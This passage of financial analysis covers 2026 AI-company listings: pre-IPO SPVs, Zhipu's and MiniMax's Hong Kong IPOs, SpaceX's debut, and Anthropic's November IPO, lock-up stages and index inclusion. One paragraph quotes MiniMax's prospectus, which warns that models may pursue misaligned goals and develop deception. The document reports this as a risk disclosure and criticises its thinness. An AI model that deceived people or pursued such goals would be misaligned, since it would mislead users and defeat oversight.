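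Other traders bet on the price through perpetual futures instead of owning shares. A perpetual future is a contract between two traders in which one gains when the quoted price rises and the other gains when it falls. It never expires and neither side delivers a share, so there is no transfer for a board to void. To keep the contract close to its reference price, the more crowded side pays the other a regular "funding" fee. On one weekend in May, traders betting on a rise in Anthropic paid funding at up to 8,700 percent a year, or about 1 percent of the position every hour. At that peak rate, a trader would need a price rise of nearly 50 percent to break even after two days.

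The prices of these contracts carried some information. On 16 November, perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid implied that Anthropic would open at $98, when the company was proposing an IPO price of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Block's *Ark buys $90 million worth of Anthropic shares on debut* (2026). The implied price was 12 percent below the opening price and within 1 percent of the close, a good result, though from a single listing.

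Prediction markets instead offer contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A price of 60 cents suggests that traders see about a 60 percent chance of the event, and several contracts together can describe a range of valuations. If "worth more than $1.5 trillion after the first day" trades at 60 cents and "more than $2 trillion" at 20 cents, traders see about a 40 percent chance of a valuation between those two figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi inferred from such markets that traders had cut their valuation of Anthropic by about 4 percent when news of its third-quarter revenue came out. Anthropic had no exchange price at the time, so there was little other evidence of how the news had affected its value. But the reliability of a prediction-market price depends on who is trading and how much money they commit, and the contracts give their holders no share of the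 company's profits.

### What happened to these claims when Anthropic listed

After Anthropic listed on 19 November, approved shareholders could eventually sell their stock on the exchange. So could an SPV with approved shares, but its investors still had to wait for the manager to sell the shares or distribute them. The wait may be long because, according to Financial Express, the last stages of the lock-up come after Anthropic's results for the second quarter of 2027.

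An SPV that had only a contract with an approved shareholder depended on that shareholder to pay. An investor whose purchase was void had no shares to sell, only a possible claim for money against the seller. The number of investors in each group is not publicly known. In early December, most of the lock-up still had months to run, so many investors may not yet know which group they are in.

The funds' investors fared differently because they held a claim on the fund, which they could sell on an exchange throughout. Some of a fund's holdings could still be in doubt, however. Destiny had acquired some of its Anthropic exposure through an SPV by 6 February, five days before Anthropic published its notice. MarketWatch's *Why a buzzy fund that advertised stakes in hot startups like Anthropic* (2026) reported that Destiny's shares plunged in the week Anthropic named the eight firms. There is no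 sign that Anthropic refused to recognise the stake, and Destiny was still trading as an Anthropic holder three days before the listing.

SPVs continued to trade after the warnings. Just before the IPO, a seller was offering more than $1 billion of existing Anthropic stock through an SPV that owned the shares directly, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic backers offer up to $500 million in IPO shares*. The asking price implied a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion, before a fee charged to the buyer, while Anthropic was seeking about $1.4 trillion. Other investors offered to resell shares they expected to receive in the IPO for 3 to 5 percent above the offer price. These resales needed a participating bank's approval and had no lock-up. At the final offer price, a buyer would have paid about $85.50 to $87 per share and had a gain at the first close.

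### The argument over access

Supporters of wider access have a serious complaint about fairness. The price of an Anthropic share rose almost fifteenfold between March 2025 and the IPO, and only people the company approved could buy at the earlier, lower prices. Someone who waited for the exchange paid $111.50 at the open. Sohail Prasad, Destiny's chief executive, says his fund exists "to unlock access" to such companies. He has a financial interest in making that case, but the exclusion he describes was real. The companies' restrictions also helped create the scarcity from which fund promoters and SPV managers profited, and a company that voids transfers protects its control over who owns its shares as well as protecting buyers.

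But the fifteenfold gain is visible only in hindsight. The first of the two Ripple funds was down nearly 42 percent on that holding. Buyers who can't inspect a company's shareholder register also have to trust the seller, which invites fraud. *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in late September the SEC described cases against fund advisers who had allegedly taken money for shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and other start-ups and never bought any. The SEC accused two men at another firm, Beyond Alpha Ventures, of defrauding 35 investors of more than $8.7 million. The SEC claims they raised nearly $6 million for pre-IPO deals and put less than half of it into them. One of the two called the allegations "completely false".

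Rules against fraud and void transfers address whether a claim is real, but they don't stop investors from overpaying for it. An investor who put $100,000 into two layers of SPVs at Anthropic's February price would have had about $228,000 at the IPO price, if everyone in the chain honoured the deal. An investor who put the same sum on 8 May into Destiny, a regulated fund with published accounts that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, had about $44,000 the day after Anthropic's debut. The dates and holdings differ, so the two results are not directly comparable. But Destiny's buyers had a sound legal claim and still paid nearly three times the fund's last reported NAV, which they could have looked up beforehand.

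## Zhipu, MiniMax and SpaceX: the listings before Anthropic's

Two Chinese AI companies listed ten months before Anthropic, which people often call the first AI laboratory on the stock market. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Linklaters (2026), one of the law firms on the deal, describes Zhipu's offering as the world's first IPO of a large AI model developer. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, listed in New York in June.

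Anthropic's claim holds in a narrower sense, because it was the first leading American developer to list as a company that sells little except AI. Zhipu and MiniMax also depend on AI models for their revenue, but they are small. MiniMax ranked tenth among the world's model developers by revenue in 2024, with 0.3 percent of the market, according to Caixin Global (2026). SpaceX is very large, but it also has rocket and satellite internet businesses.

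### Two small companies with large losses

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It planned to list in Shanghai but switched to Hong Kong when the mainland regulator gave no feedback, according to Caixin Global (2026). MiniMax, founded in 2022, makes consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI and earns most of its revenue outside China. The two offerings were nearly the same size.

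| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Shares sold | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Money raised | HK$4.35 billion ($560 million) | HK$4.82 billion ($619 million) |
| Company's value at the offer price | about HK$51 billion | about HK$51 billion |
| Revenue | 191 million yuan ($26.5 million), first half of 2025 | $53.4 million, first nine months of 2025 |
| Net loss, same period | 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) | $512 million |

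The offering terms come from Baker McKenzie (2026), which advised on Zhipu's listing, and from a Reuters story published by DealStreetAsia, *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. MiniMax's value at the offer price is that price multiplied by its share count.

Computing explains much of Zhipu's loss. The company spent 1.15 billion yuan on it in six months, six times its revenue. At the rate it was losing money, the IPO proceeds would last about ten months. MiniMax's loss is harder to explain, because research cost only $180 million of the $512 million. Part of the rest is probably an accounting charge. When a private company's preferred shares gain value, the company can record a loss without spending any cash.

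At the offer price, buyers paid more than 120 times Zhipu's annualised revenue and about 90 times MiniMax's, while OpenAI's investors paid about 36 times 2026 revenue in November. Buyers of the two listings were paying for growth. Zhipu's revenue had risen 325 percent in a year, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, and MiniMax's had nearly tripled. But growth from a few million dollars in revenue is weak evidence of how fast a company with a few billion will grow.

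### A price set by one share in twenty

MiniMax's shares closed 109 percent above the offer price on their first day, according to trend's *Chinesische KI-Firmen mit Traumstart an Hongkonger Börse*. By 14 May, MiniMax's shares had risen more than fivefold and Zhipu's almost tenfold. HSBC estimated at the time that investors could freely trade only 5 percent of MiniMax's shares and 4 percent of Zhipu's, according to Sing Tao Headline's *MiniMax及智谱自由流通股比例仅半成 禁售期7月届满「空军」恐出动* (2026).

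The float was so small partly because of how Hong Kong offerings work. Before an offering opens, the company signs up "cornerstone" investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount at the offer price and agree not to sell for about six months. Cornerstone investors took 25.7 million of the 37.4 million shares Zhipu offered and more than half of MiniMax's. MiniMax initially set aside only about 5 percent of its offering for the Hong Kong public.

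Betting against either company was expensive. Borrowing MiniMax shares to sell them short cost about 39 percent of their price a year, and borrowing Zhipu shares cost 27 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for an ordinary liquid stock. Bush Chu, a fund manager at Aberdeen, said the locked-up shares limited short selling and delayed the effect of negative views on the price.

The fee was a smaller problem for short sellers than the risk of a rising price, though. Someone who shorted MiniMax on 14 May would have paid about 6 percent in fees by 6 July, while the price fell 61 percent. Shorting Zhipu on the same day would have led to a loss of $1.67 for every dollar of shares sold when the price peaked at HK$2,980, up from HK$1,115. An investor who was right that both shares were too expensive could still have gone bankrupt by shorting Zhipu.

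| Date in 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| January, offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| 14 May | HK$1,115 | HK$853.50 |
| 6 July | HK$1,664 | HK$331.60 |
| 9 July, morning | HK$2,086 | HK$375.60 |

The table leaves out some of the largest movements. Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993 on 29 May, valuing the company at more than HK$880 billion. Over the next two weeks, Zhipu and MiniMax shares lost almost half their value, although both had just joined the Hang Seng Tech index, according to Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). Zhipu then climbed to its peak of HK$2,980 (張, *智譜及MiniMax俱瀉逾4% 半年禁售期將屆滿 投資者率先沽貨*).

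A small float can't fully explain these prices. The two companies listed a day apart at about the same value, with about the same fraction of their shares in circulation. Six months later Zhipu traded at 18 times its offer price and MiniMax at 2.3 times. Investors had clearly come to prefer Zhipu's business, whether or not they had good reasons. The small float made each change of opinion move the price further than it otherwise would have.

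### When the lock-ups ended

HSBC expected the scarcity premium to fade in July, when the first lock-ups ended and more rivals were preparing to list. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) reported that shares worth $11.5 billion were about to become tradable. Zhipu's cornerstone investors held HK$46 billion of them, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startups Zhipu, MiniMax face pressure as $50b lock-ups expire* (2026). MiniMax's cornerstone investors held only HK$5.7 billion, but many of its earlier shareholders became free to sell in the same week. Estimates of how much of MiniMax became tradable that week range from 49 to 65 percent.

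Both stocks fell in the days before the lock-ups expired. On 8 July, Zhipu rose 13.4 percent and MiniMax 12 percent, and both were rising again the next morning. Holders of nearly 70 percent of the cornerstone shares released at Zhipu had said they would keep them. MiniMax announced similar intentions among more than 80 percent of its early and cornerstone investors, according to Sing Tao Headline's *智谱及Minimax打破「解禁必跌」魔咒 获基投许诺长期持有 未来具染蓝可能性* (2026).

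In the model by Hong and colleagues, the price drops on the day a lock-up ends. Here the drop came early, and it reversed when traders learned that insiders planned to sell less than feared. But a Hong Kong analyst quoted in the same article thought the rally came from traders betting that both companies would join the main Hang Seng index, which would force index funds to buy. Both explanations could be true. The analyst also pointed out that demand from index funds would give large holders an ideal opportunity to sell. The insiders' pledges were only statements of intent.

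Zhipu itself did take advantage of the high price. Within days it issued new shares for HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), according to Linklaters (2026). That was seven times what it had raised in its January IPO. Existing owners gave up about 8.5 percent of the company in the IPO, but only 3 to 4 percent in the new sale, assuming the shares sold near the 9 July price. Although that price came from trading in a small fraction of the company, the sale raised enough to pay for a great deal of computing. The bigger test of the price will start in January 2027, when the lock-ups on another 40 percent of Zhipu's shares begin to end.

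### Export controls in detail, alignment in a paragraph

MiniMax's draft prospectus mentions that advanced AI could slip out of control. It warns that models may "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests" and may develop unexpected abilities such as strategic planning or deception. It adds that competitive pressure, or untrustworthy systems from other developers, "could lead to harmful outcomes". The damage it then describes is to MiniMax, in the form of a worse reputation, closer attention from regulators and less trust from users. The same section covers deepfakes, phishing, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and China's rules on online content.

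MiniMax is much more specific about export controls. It describes the American rules of October 2022 and December 2024 on advanced chips, and a later rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. It says that it doesn't depend on American technology to any material extent, but that its suppliers in China could struggle to get hardware. It also warns that an American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, in force since January 2025, could make it harder to raise money from US investors.

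MiniMax acknowledges that many rivals have more money, data and technical resources, and that it could lose pricing power if it falls behind. The most specific risk is a copyright suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, which list about 500 works and claim up to $150,000 for each. The worst case is therefore about $75 million, more than MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025.

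Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company from later lawsuits, so the amount of detail is a poor guide to how likely the company thinks each danger is. MiniMax says it takes no view on likelihood. Copyright claims have a figure attached because the law sets one, but no comparable rule exists for a deceptive AI system, and investors who wanted to price in that risk got no help estimating its size.

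Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas, has been more optimistic with its shareholders. In a March 2026 filing, it gave them a formula for the commercial value of artificial general intelligence: the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the amount of text that customers process. Neither the "upper bound of intelligence" nor the result has a unit, so the formula is closer to a slogan than a valuation method. It also has no term for risk.

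### SpaceX sells several businesses in one share

SpaceX's offering was much larger. The company sold shares at $135 on 11 June 2026, a price that valued it at about $1.77 trillion. The sale raised $75 billion, or about $86 billion after the underwriters used their over-allotment option to sell roughly 15 percent more shares. The basic offering was only about 4 percent of the company, similar to the float in Hong Kong. Investors traded 520 million shares on the first day, almost as many as the 556 million in the basic offering, according to Artvoice's *SpaceX Stock Price Closed At $161 On Its First Day*.

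The shares closed that day at $160.95 and reached $225.64 within days, then fell as low as $104.83, according to finanzen.at's *If You'd Invested $10,000 in SpaceX at Its IPO* (2026). They closed at $138.74 on 3 December and were trading at $131.55 late the next day, just below the offer price. A lock-up on up to 798 million more shares ends on 8 December, according to *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026), and that could release more shares than SpaceX sold in the IPO.

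SpaceX's market value covers several businesses besides AI. At the time of the IPO, the company earned most of its profit from Starlink, its satellite internet service, according to Income Magazine's *SpaceX a încheiat prima sa zi de tranzacţionare*. It also launches rockets, owns the social network X, and develops the Grok models that came with xAI. Analysts often value such a company by a "sum of the parts", estimating the value of each business separately and adding up the results. An investor can also subtract the estimated value of the other businesses from the market value to see what the market is apparently paying for AI.

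The answer depends heavily on the value subtracted for the rest of SpaceX. The table uses three invented figures for that value, along with the share count at the IPO.

| Assumed value of everything except AI | AI business at the $135 offer price | At the $225.64 high | At the $104.83 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $1.17 trillion | $2.36 trillion | $770 billion |
| $1 trillion | $770 billion | $1.96 trillion | $370 billion |
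| $1.4 trillion | $370 billion | $1.56 trillion | minus $30 billion |

At the offer price alone, the implied value of the AI business varies by a factor of three. Analysts disagreed by more than enough to produce that range. Their first-day price targets ran from $63 to $190 a share, or from about $830 billion to $2.5 trillion for the company. If the analysts with the lowest and highest targets both valued everything except AI at $800 billion, the first valued the AI business at under $30 billion and the second at $1.7 trillion. But they may have disagreed about Starlink instead, and the targets alone don't show which.

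SpaceX's AI division brought in $7.6 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter, so by sales SpaceX is now mostly an AI company. But the division rents out computing power from xAI's data centres. Those rents depend on how much AI developers will pay for chips, and they could stay high even if SpaceX's own models failed. A company that rents out data centres can do well at different times from a model developer, partly because higher rents raise costs for developers that have to pay them.

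The causes of price movements are just as hard to identify. SpaceX fell about 5 percent on 4 December. That day the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely grown since September, and AI shares fell broadly, according to finanzen.at's *Why SpaceX Stock Is Down Today* (2026). Tesla's chair had also just said that Tesla and SpaceX had not yet agreed on a merger, and the lock-up was due to end in four days. Elon Musk holds about 82 percent of the votes, as *SpaceX Aktie* (2026) reports, so the price also depends on what investors expect him to do next.

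### What this told investors about Anthropic

By November, anyone pricing Anthropic knew that the market could absorb an offering of $75 billion or more. They also had good reason to distrust the first weeks of trading, because SpaceX's high was more than twice its low and Zhipu's value could halve and recover within about a month. The Hong Kong lock-ups suggested that the intentions of large holders mattered more than the number of shares they were free to sell, though this evidence comes from only two companies in one week.

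Investors could not use the valuation of any of the three to value another AI developer. At the multiple of revenue that MiniMax's first buyers paid, OpenAI would have been worth about $3.2 trillion in November, more than two and a half times the valuation its own investors agreed to. The three companies also could not show how much profit a large model developer can keep after paying for its computing, because Zhipu and MiniMax were too small and lost too much money, and SpaceX was earning money by renting computing out.

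## Anthropic's November 2026 listing

Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026 and began presenting the offering to investors in the second week of November. It proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion with all shares counted (Business Today, 2026).

November 2026 was a bad month for a large listing. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On 18 November, eight of the year's ten largest American listings closed below their offer prices, and the ten had lost 23 percent on average, a Saxo Bank strategist calculated in Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless priced its shares above the range that evening and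 increased the size of the offering. The company's announcement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), gives a price of $83 and a total of 980 million shares.

Investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares available, Asianet Newsable reported, while *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, said only "several times". Order books overstate demand because investors who expect the banks to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more than they want. If the sevenfold orders had reflected real demand, nearly $500 billion of it would have gone unmet at $83, but four trading days later the shares were available below that price.

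### Who sold what

Newspapers gave several totals for the money raised, from $81 billion to $107 billion, because the deal had four parts.

| Part of the deal | Shares | Money at $83 a share | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Founders' shares | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | The seven co-founders |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
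| Private placement | about 313 million | $26 billion | Anthropic |

The first two rows add up to the 980 million shares and $81.3 billion in most headlines. That beat the previous record, the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Hindustan Times put the banks' fees at $550 million, less than 0.7 percent of the $81.3 billion, in a headline linked from its article *Anthropic stock hits $2 trillion valuation*.

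Business Today reported that each founder planned to sell about $260 million of stock, which matches the top of the proposed range. If the seven sold equal amounts, each sold about 3.38 million shares for $280 million at the final price. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives the same amount for Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The founders kept most of their stakes, each worth more than $18 billion at $78 a share.

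The underwriters had 30 days to buy another 147 million shares at the offer price. Underwriters usually sell such extra shares at the start and obtain them afterwards. If the market price falls below the offer price, they can buy the shares on the exchange, which supports the price. If the market price rises, they use the option to buy them from the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) reports that the underwriters exercised the option, raising the IPO total to $93.5 billion.

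In the private placement, Anthropic sold shares directly to technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia bought $10 billion worth. Several of these buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so, like Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI's March round, they could expect to get some of the money back as sales. According to Financial Express, the preliminary prospectus gave a planned total of 351.35 million of these shares, which works out at $74 each, the middle of the range. The table shows 313 million, assuming the buyers paid the final price.

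Ranganathan notes in *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* that these shares, unlike the insiders' holdings, have no lock-up. But they are restricted securities, so their owners can't freely sell them on the exchange the next day. They count toward Anthropic's total shares but not yet toward its free float.

### Two weeks of trading

The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price. They reached $115 and closed at $97.17, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) and several other outlets. Anthropic would have received $13.6 billion more if it had sold its own shares at the closing price. Within a week the market price had fallen below $83, so the first-day gain is weak evidence that the banks had priced the offering too low.

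On 20 November the shares fell by as much as 10 percent before the market opened. On 24 November they closed below $83 for the first time, and the next day they dropped to $73.85 before recovering to $82.79, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). They rose about 11 percent on 27 November, the next trading day, and kept climbing. On 3 December they closed at $121.04, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Inquisitr uses AI tools to produce its stories, but the figure is consistent with NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026), which puts the gain at more than 45 percent.

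That gain is measured from the offer price. Someone who bought at the first day's close was up 25 percent by 3 December. Someone who bought at that day's open was down by a third on 25 November but up 9 percent by 3 December.

The supply of shares explains the first day's trading fairly well. The banks had told prospective buyers that existing backers would get priority, so some new investors received fewer shares than they had requested. Those who wanted more had to buy them on the exchange, where few holders were selling yet. But employees and directors could sell up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day, or about 315 million shares, a third as many as the IPO had put on the market. Nobody has published how many they sold, but a shortage of sellers that eased during the day would produce an early high and a lower close. By the next morning, traders were openly worried about insider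 selling.

Supply explains much less of the price movement over the following two weeks. The lock-up released no further shares, yet the price fell to $73.85 and then rose 64 percent from that low in five trading days. Investors must have changed their minds about what they would pay or when to sell. At least part of the fall was market-wide. On 20 November, stock indexes in Korea, Japan and Taiwan dropped by 4 to 6 percent, and American AI shares were down before the American market opened. The causes of the recovery are less clear.

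The small float could still have made both movements larger, because when so few shares are on the market, one large investor's change of mind can move the price of every share. Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, asked for $5 billion of shares in the IPO, its largest request ever. The request equaled 6 percent of the $81.3 billion offering but less than half a percent of the company's value at the offer price.

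### Two share counts and two company values

Reported market values for Anthropic differed by hundreds of billions of dollars at the same share price. Marketplace gave a value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the $97.17 close, while a headline summary on EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) gave $1.27 trillion for the same day.

The outlets counted different shares. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that there were about 13.2 billion shares after the offering. Antena 3's *Anthropic a ajuns la o evaluare de 2 trilioane de dolari*, citing CNN, gives a fully diluted count of about 18.14 billion. Multiplying each count by the share price gives the following values.

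| Moment | Share price | Value of 13.2 billion existing shares | Value of 18.14 billion fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| Open, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $0.97 trillion | $1.34 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $1.60 trillion | $2.20 trillion |

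Valuations of about $1.6 trillion and well over $2 trillion were therefore both calculated correctly in early December. The gap of almost 5 billion shares affects the valuation more than the entire swing in the share price on the first day of trading.

Neither count gives exactly the fraction of the company that one share represents. The lower count leaves out shares that Anthropic has already promised to people. The higher count may treat every promise as a whole share, which overstates dilution if some are options. An employee with an option to buy a share at $20 has to pay the company $20, so at a market price of $100 the option dilutes other shareholders only as much as 0.8 of a share. Some awards will also lapse when staff leave. The higher, fully diluted count is usually closer for a company that pays its staff largely in stock, and it is comparable with the $965 billion valuation from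 Anthropic's May funding round if that valuation was also fully diluted.

The size of the float also depends on whether it is measured against fully diluted or existing shares. The 980 million shares sold were 5.4 percent of the fully diluted total and 7.4 percent of existing shares. Many articles say 6 percent, which would have been correct for the 825 million shares originally planned. With the underwriters' 147 million shares and the most that employees could sell on the first day, the tradable portion rises to at most about 11 percent of existing shares. Fewer shares are for sale on a given day, because many IPO buyers intend to hold.

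### The staged lock-up

Anthropic's IPO lock-up ends in more than twenty steps over a year, whereas most end on one date. Some steps fall on fixed dates, and others are tied to the publication of Anthropic's results. *Anthropic Aktie* gives the final figures for the releases up to February, and Financial Express gives figures for the later releases from the preliminary prospectus.

| When holders may sell | Maximum number of shares |
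|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, the first trading day | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
| Five dates in the following ten weeks | 474 million each |
| Two trading days after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 17 May at the latest | 3.0 billion |
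| Four dates in the following eleven weeks | 449 million each |
| Two trading days after the second-quarter results | 562 million |
| Five dates in the following twelve weeks | 505 million each |
| Two trading days after the third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 at the latest | 1.9 billion |

These are limits, and holders may sell far less. The limits add up to about 15.5 billion shares, more than the 12.2 billion existing shares that were not in the IPO, so they must include shares not yet issued under awards and convertible securities, or count some shares at more than one stage.

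The release on 15 December could add 303 million shares, worth $37 billion at the 3 December price, to the 980 million sold in the IPO. Existing holders paid an average of $11.49 a share, and the first investors paid 26 cents in 2021, adjusted for the later share split. *Anthropic Aktie* points out that most of these holders would still have a large gain at $40, so a fall in the price need not stop them selling. However, the purchase price is a poor guide to whether they will sell, because a holder who expects the shares to double has a reason to keep them whatever they cost, while one whose whole fortune is in the company has a reason to sell some even if the outlook is excellent.

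After the initial 10 percent, employees may sell another 35 percent once the company has published its first results. From then on, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. US rules require at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. At most large technology companies, only senior executives routinely use such plans. The plans reduce the risk of insider trading and prevent a sudden fall in the price from setting off a rush of new employee orders the same day.

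The seven founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, though they may transfer up to 29 percent starting in May 2027 or earlier. Antena 3 reports that they have also pledged 80 percent of their stakes to charitable causes. Charities usually have to sell donated shares to fund their work, so the pledges could eventually increase the supply of shares for sale.

A staged lock-up spreads selling over many dates, but it also gives traders a new date to worry about every few weeks. Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted by Financial Express, compared Anthropic with Cerebras, a chip company that sold 30 million shares at $185 in May. Cerebras stock stayed near the offer price for months, then fell in late September as locked-up shares steadily came onto the market. In Hong Kong, by contrast, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax rose when their cornerstone investors became free to sell,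 because many had said they would not sell. The schedule does not show whether Anthropic's holders will sell.

### What index funds have to buy

An index fund aims to match a published index of shares, such as the Nasdaq-100, which covers 100 large non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq. When the index provider adds a company, the fund has to buy its shares whatever the price. A fund manager who buys much earlier or later than the official date risks earning a different return from the index, so managers make most of these purchases around the market close just before the change takes effect.

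Newly listed companies used to wait weeks or months to join the main indexes. In 2026 several index providers adopted or changed fast-entry rules, which admit very large new listings much sooner. Nasdaq now accepts a company into the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days if its total value would place it among the index's 40 largest. FTSE Russell can add a company after five trading days if the value of its tradable shares ranks in the top 500. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq* describes these tests, drawing on the research firm Morningstar.

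Index funds' purchases of Anthropic shares come in stages. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, checked the first day's closing price and then scheduled Anthropic's addition for the close on 30 November. FTSE Russell will add the company to the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, after the close on 11 December. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 and FTSE Russell's global indexes on Monday 21 December, so funds that follow those indexes will do most of their buying by the close on Friday 18 December.

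SpaceX joined the Russell 1000 about a week after its debut and the Nasdaq-100 within a month. Anthropic's wait is longer because it listed just before the index providers' regular December reviews, and they chose to add it along with the other changes from those reviews. Anthropic will have to wait at least a year to join the S&P 500, which requires positive earnings both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. It does not yet meet that requirement because it has heavy losses under standard accounting rules.

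Before the listing, the investment bank Berenberg estimated that index funds would buy more than $19 billion of shares in the first month, and the data firm Intropic estimated that they would buy 29 percent of the shares sold, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*. Published figures for purchases by Nasdaq-100 funds alone vary. The lowest, about $4.5 billion, covers only Invesco QQQ, the best known of these funds. Inquisitr, citing Investing.com, gives about $6 billion for all of them. JPMorgan estimated $12.7 billion on 1 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says*.

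The remaining factor of two could come from how much of Anthropic the index counts. Products that follow the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion. Apple, worth $5.04 trillion, makes up 13 percent of the index, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026), so the companies in it have a combined counted value of roughly $38.8 trillion. The funds therefore own about 2.1 percent of whatever value the index counts for each company:

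purchases = (fund assets ÷ total value of the index) × counted value of the company

The funds would need about $33 billion of Anthropic's shares if the index counted all existing shares, worth $1.6 trillion on 3 December, and $2.4 billion if it counted only the 7.4 percent sold in the IPO. Most index providers count only tradable shares, but Nasdaq starts from a company's total value and applies a multiplier when the float is small, which gives Anthropic more weight than it would have in other providers' indexes. On these assumptions, JPMorgan's figure implies that the index would count about 39 percent of the company, and the $6 billion figure about 18 percent. The estimates may also differ in the share price they use or the funds they include, and neither article explains how its estimate was calculated.

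Index funds need to buy a nearly fixed number of shares whatever the price, because a higher price raises the company's weight in the index by the same proportion. At the 3 December price, the two estimates of Nasdaq-100 demand come to about 50 million and 105 million shares. Up to 303 million shares become free to sell on 15 December, three days before most of that buying. Index funds could buy all the newly freed shares that are sold only if holders kept at least two thirds of them.

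Traders also know the dates, so they can buy shares beforehand, sell them to the funds on the day and keep any profit. This makes the price rise happen earlier or removes it. SpaceX shares rose to 50 percent above their $150 opening price by the third day of trading and drifted lower after the first 15 days. They fell nearly 7 percent on the day the company joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, Mint reports. Early buyers selling to the funds may have caused the fall, though a one-day move in one stock could have other causes.

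Anthropic closed below its offer price on its fourth trading day, before any of the index purchases, whereas SpaceX stayed above its own for its first 15. This early trading didn't support Ranganathan's prediction, made a week before the listing, that forced buyers would largely determine Anthropic's price in its first weeks. Carsten Hesse of Berenberg had expected the later dates for index purchases to make for a "slightly less squeezy share price situation". Employees' freedom to sell on the first day and the fall in AI shares probably mattered at least as much as those dates.

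The recovery fits the prediction better. Anthropic's shares rose about 11 percent on the last trading day before the MSCI change. They gained another 8 percent on 3 December, before Nasdaq announced its decision that evening. The announcement added only about 2 percent. Most investors already expected the decision, since JPMorgan had forecast it two days earlier. Index buying may have contributed to the rise, but the timetable was public before the shares fell, so it is hard to see why index buying would have lifted them by 64 percent a week later.

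### How far the price applies to the whole company

Between the low of 25 November and the close of 3 December, the value of the shares sold in the IPO rose by $46 billion. The same price change across all existing shares added $620 billion to Anthropic's market value, or $860 billion on a fully diluted basis. The owners of nearly all those shares could not have sold them at either price, and the price would have been different if they had all been free to try.

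This is true to some extent of every listed company, because most shareholders don't trade on a given day. But contracts kept about nine tenths of Anthropic's existing shares off the market. Holders of locked-up shares who thought $121 was far too high could not sell them. Other sceptics could sell the stock short, but no reliable figures show how easy or expensive it was to borrow the shares. In the model by Hong and colleagues, a small float lets the most optimistic investors set the price, so the December values are more likely to overstate than understate what investors as a whole thought the company was worth.

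The release dates were public, however, and a buyer who paid $121.04 on 3 December knew that another 303 million shares could be sold twelve days later and billions more by the summer. Someone who expected those sales to push the price down to $90 should have waited. The price therefore reflects buyers' guesses about future supply, even if it leaves out the opinions of people who couldn't trade. Those buyers also had audited accounts, a full prospectus and an open market. The investors who valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion the same month had none of these.

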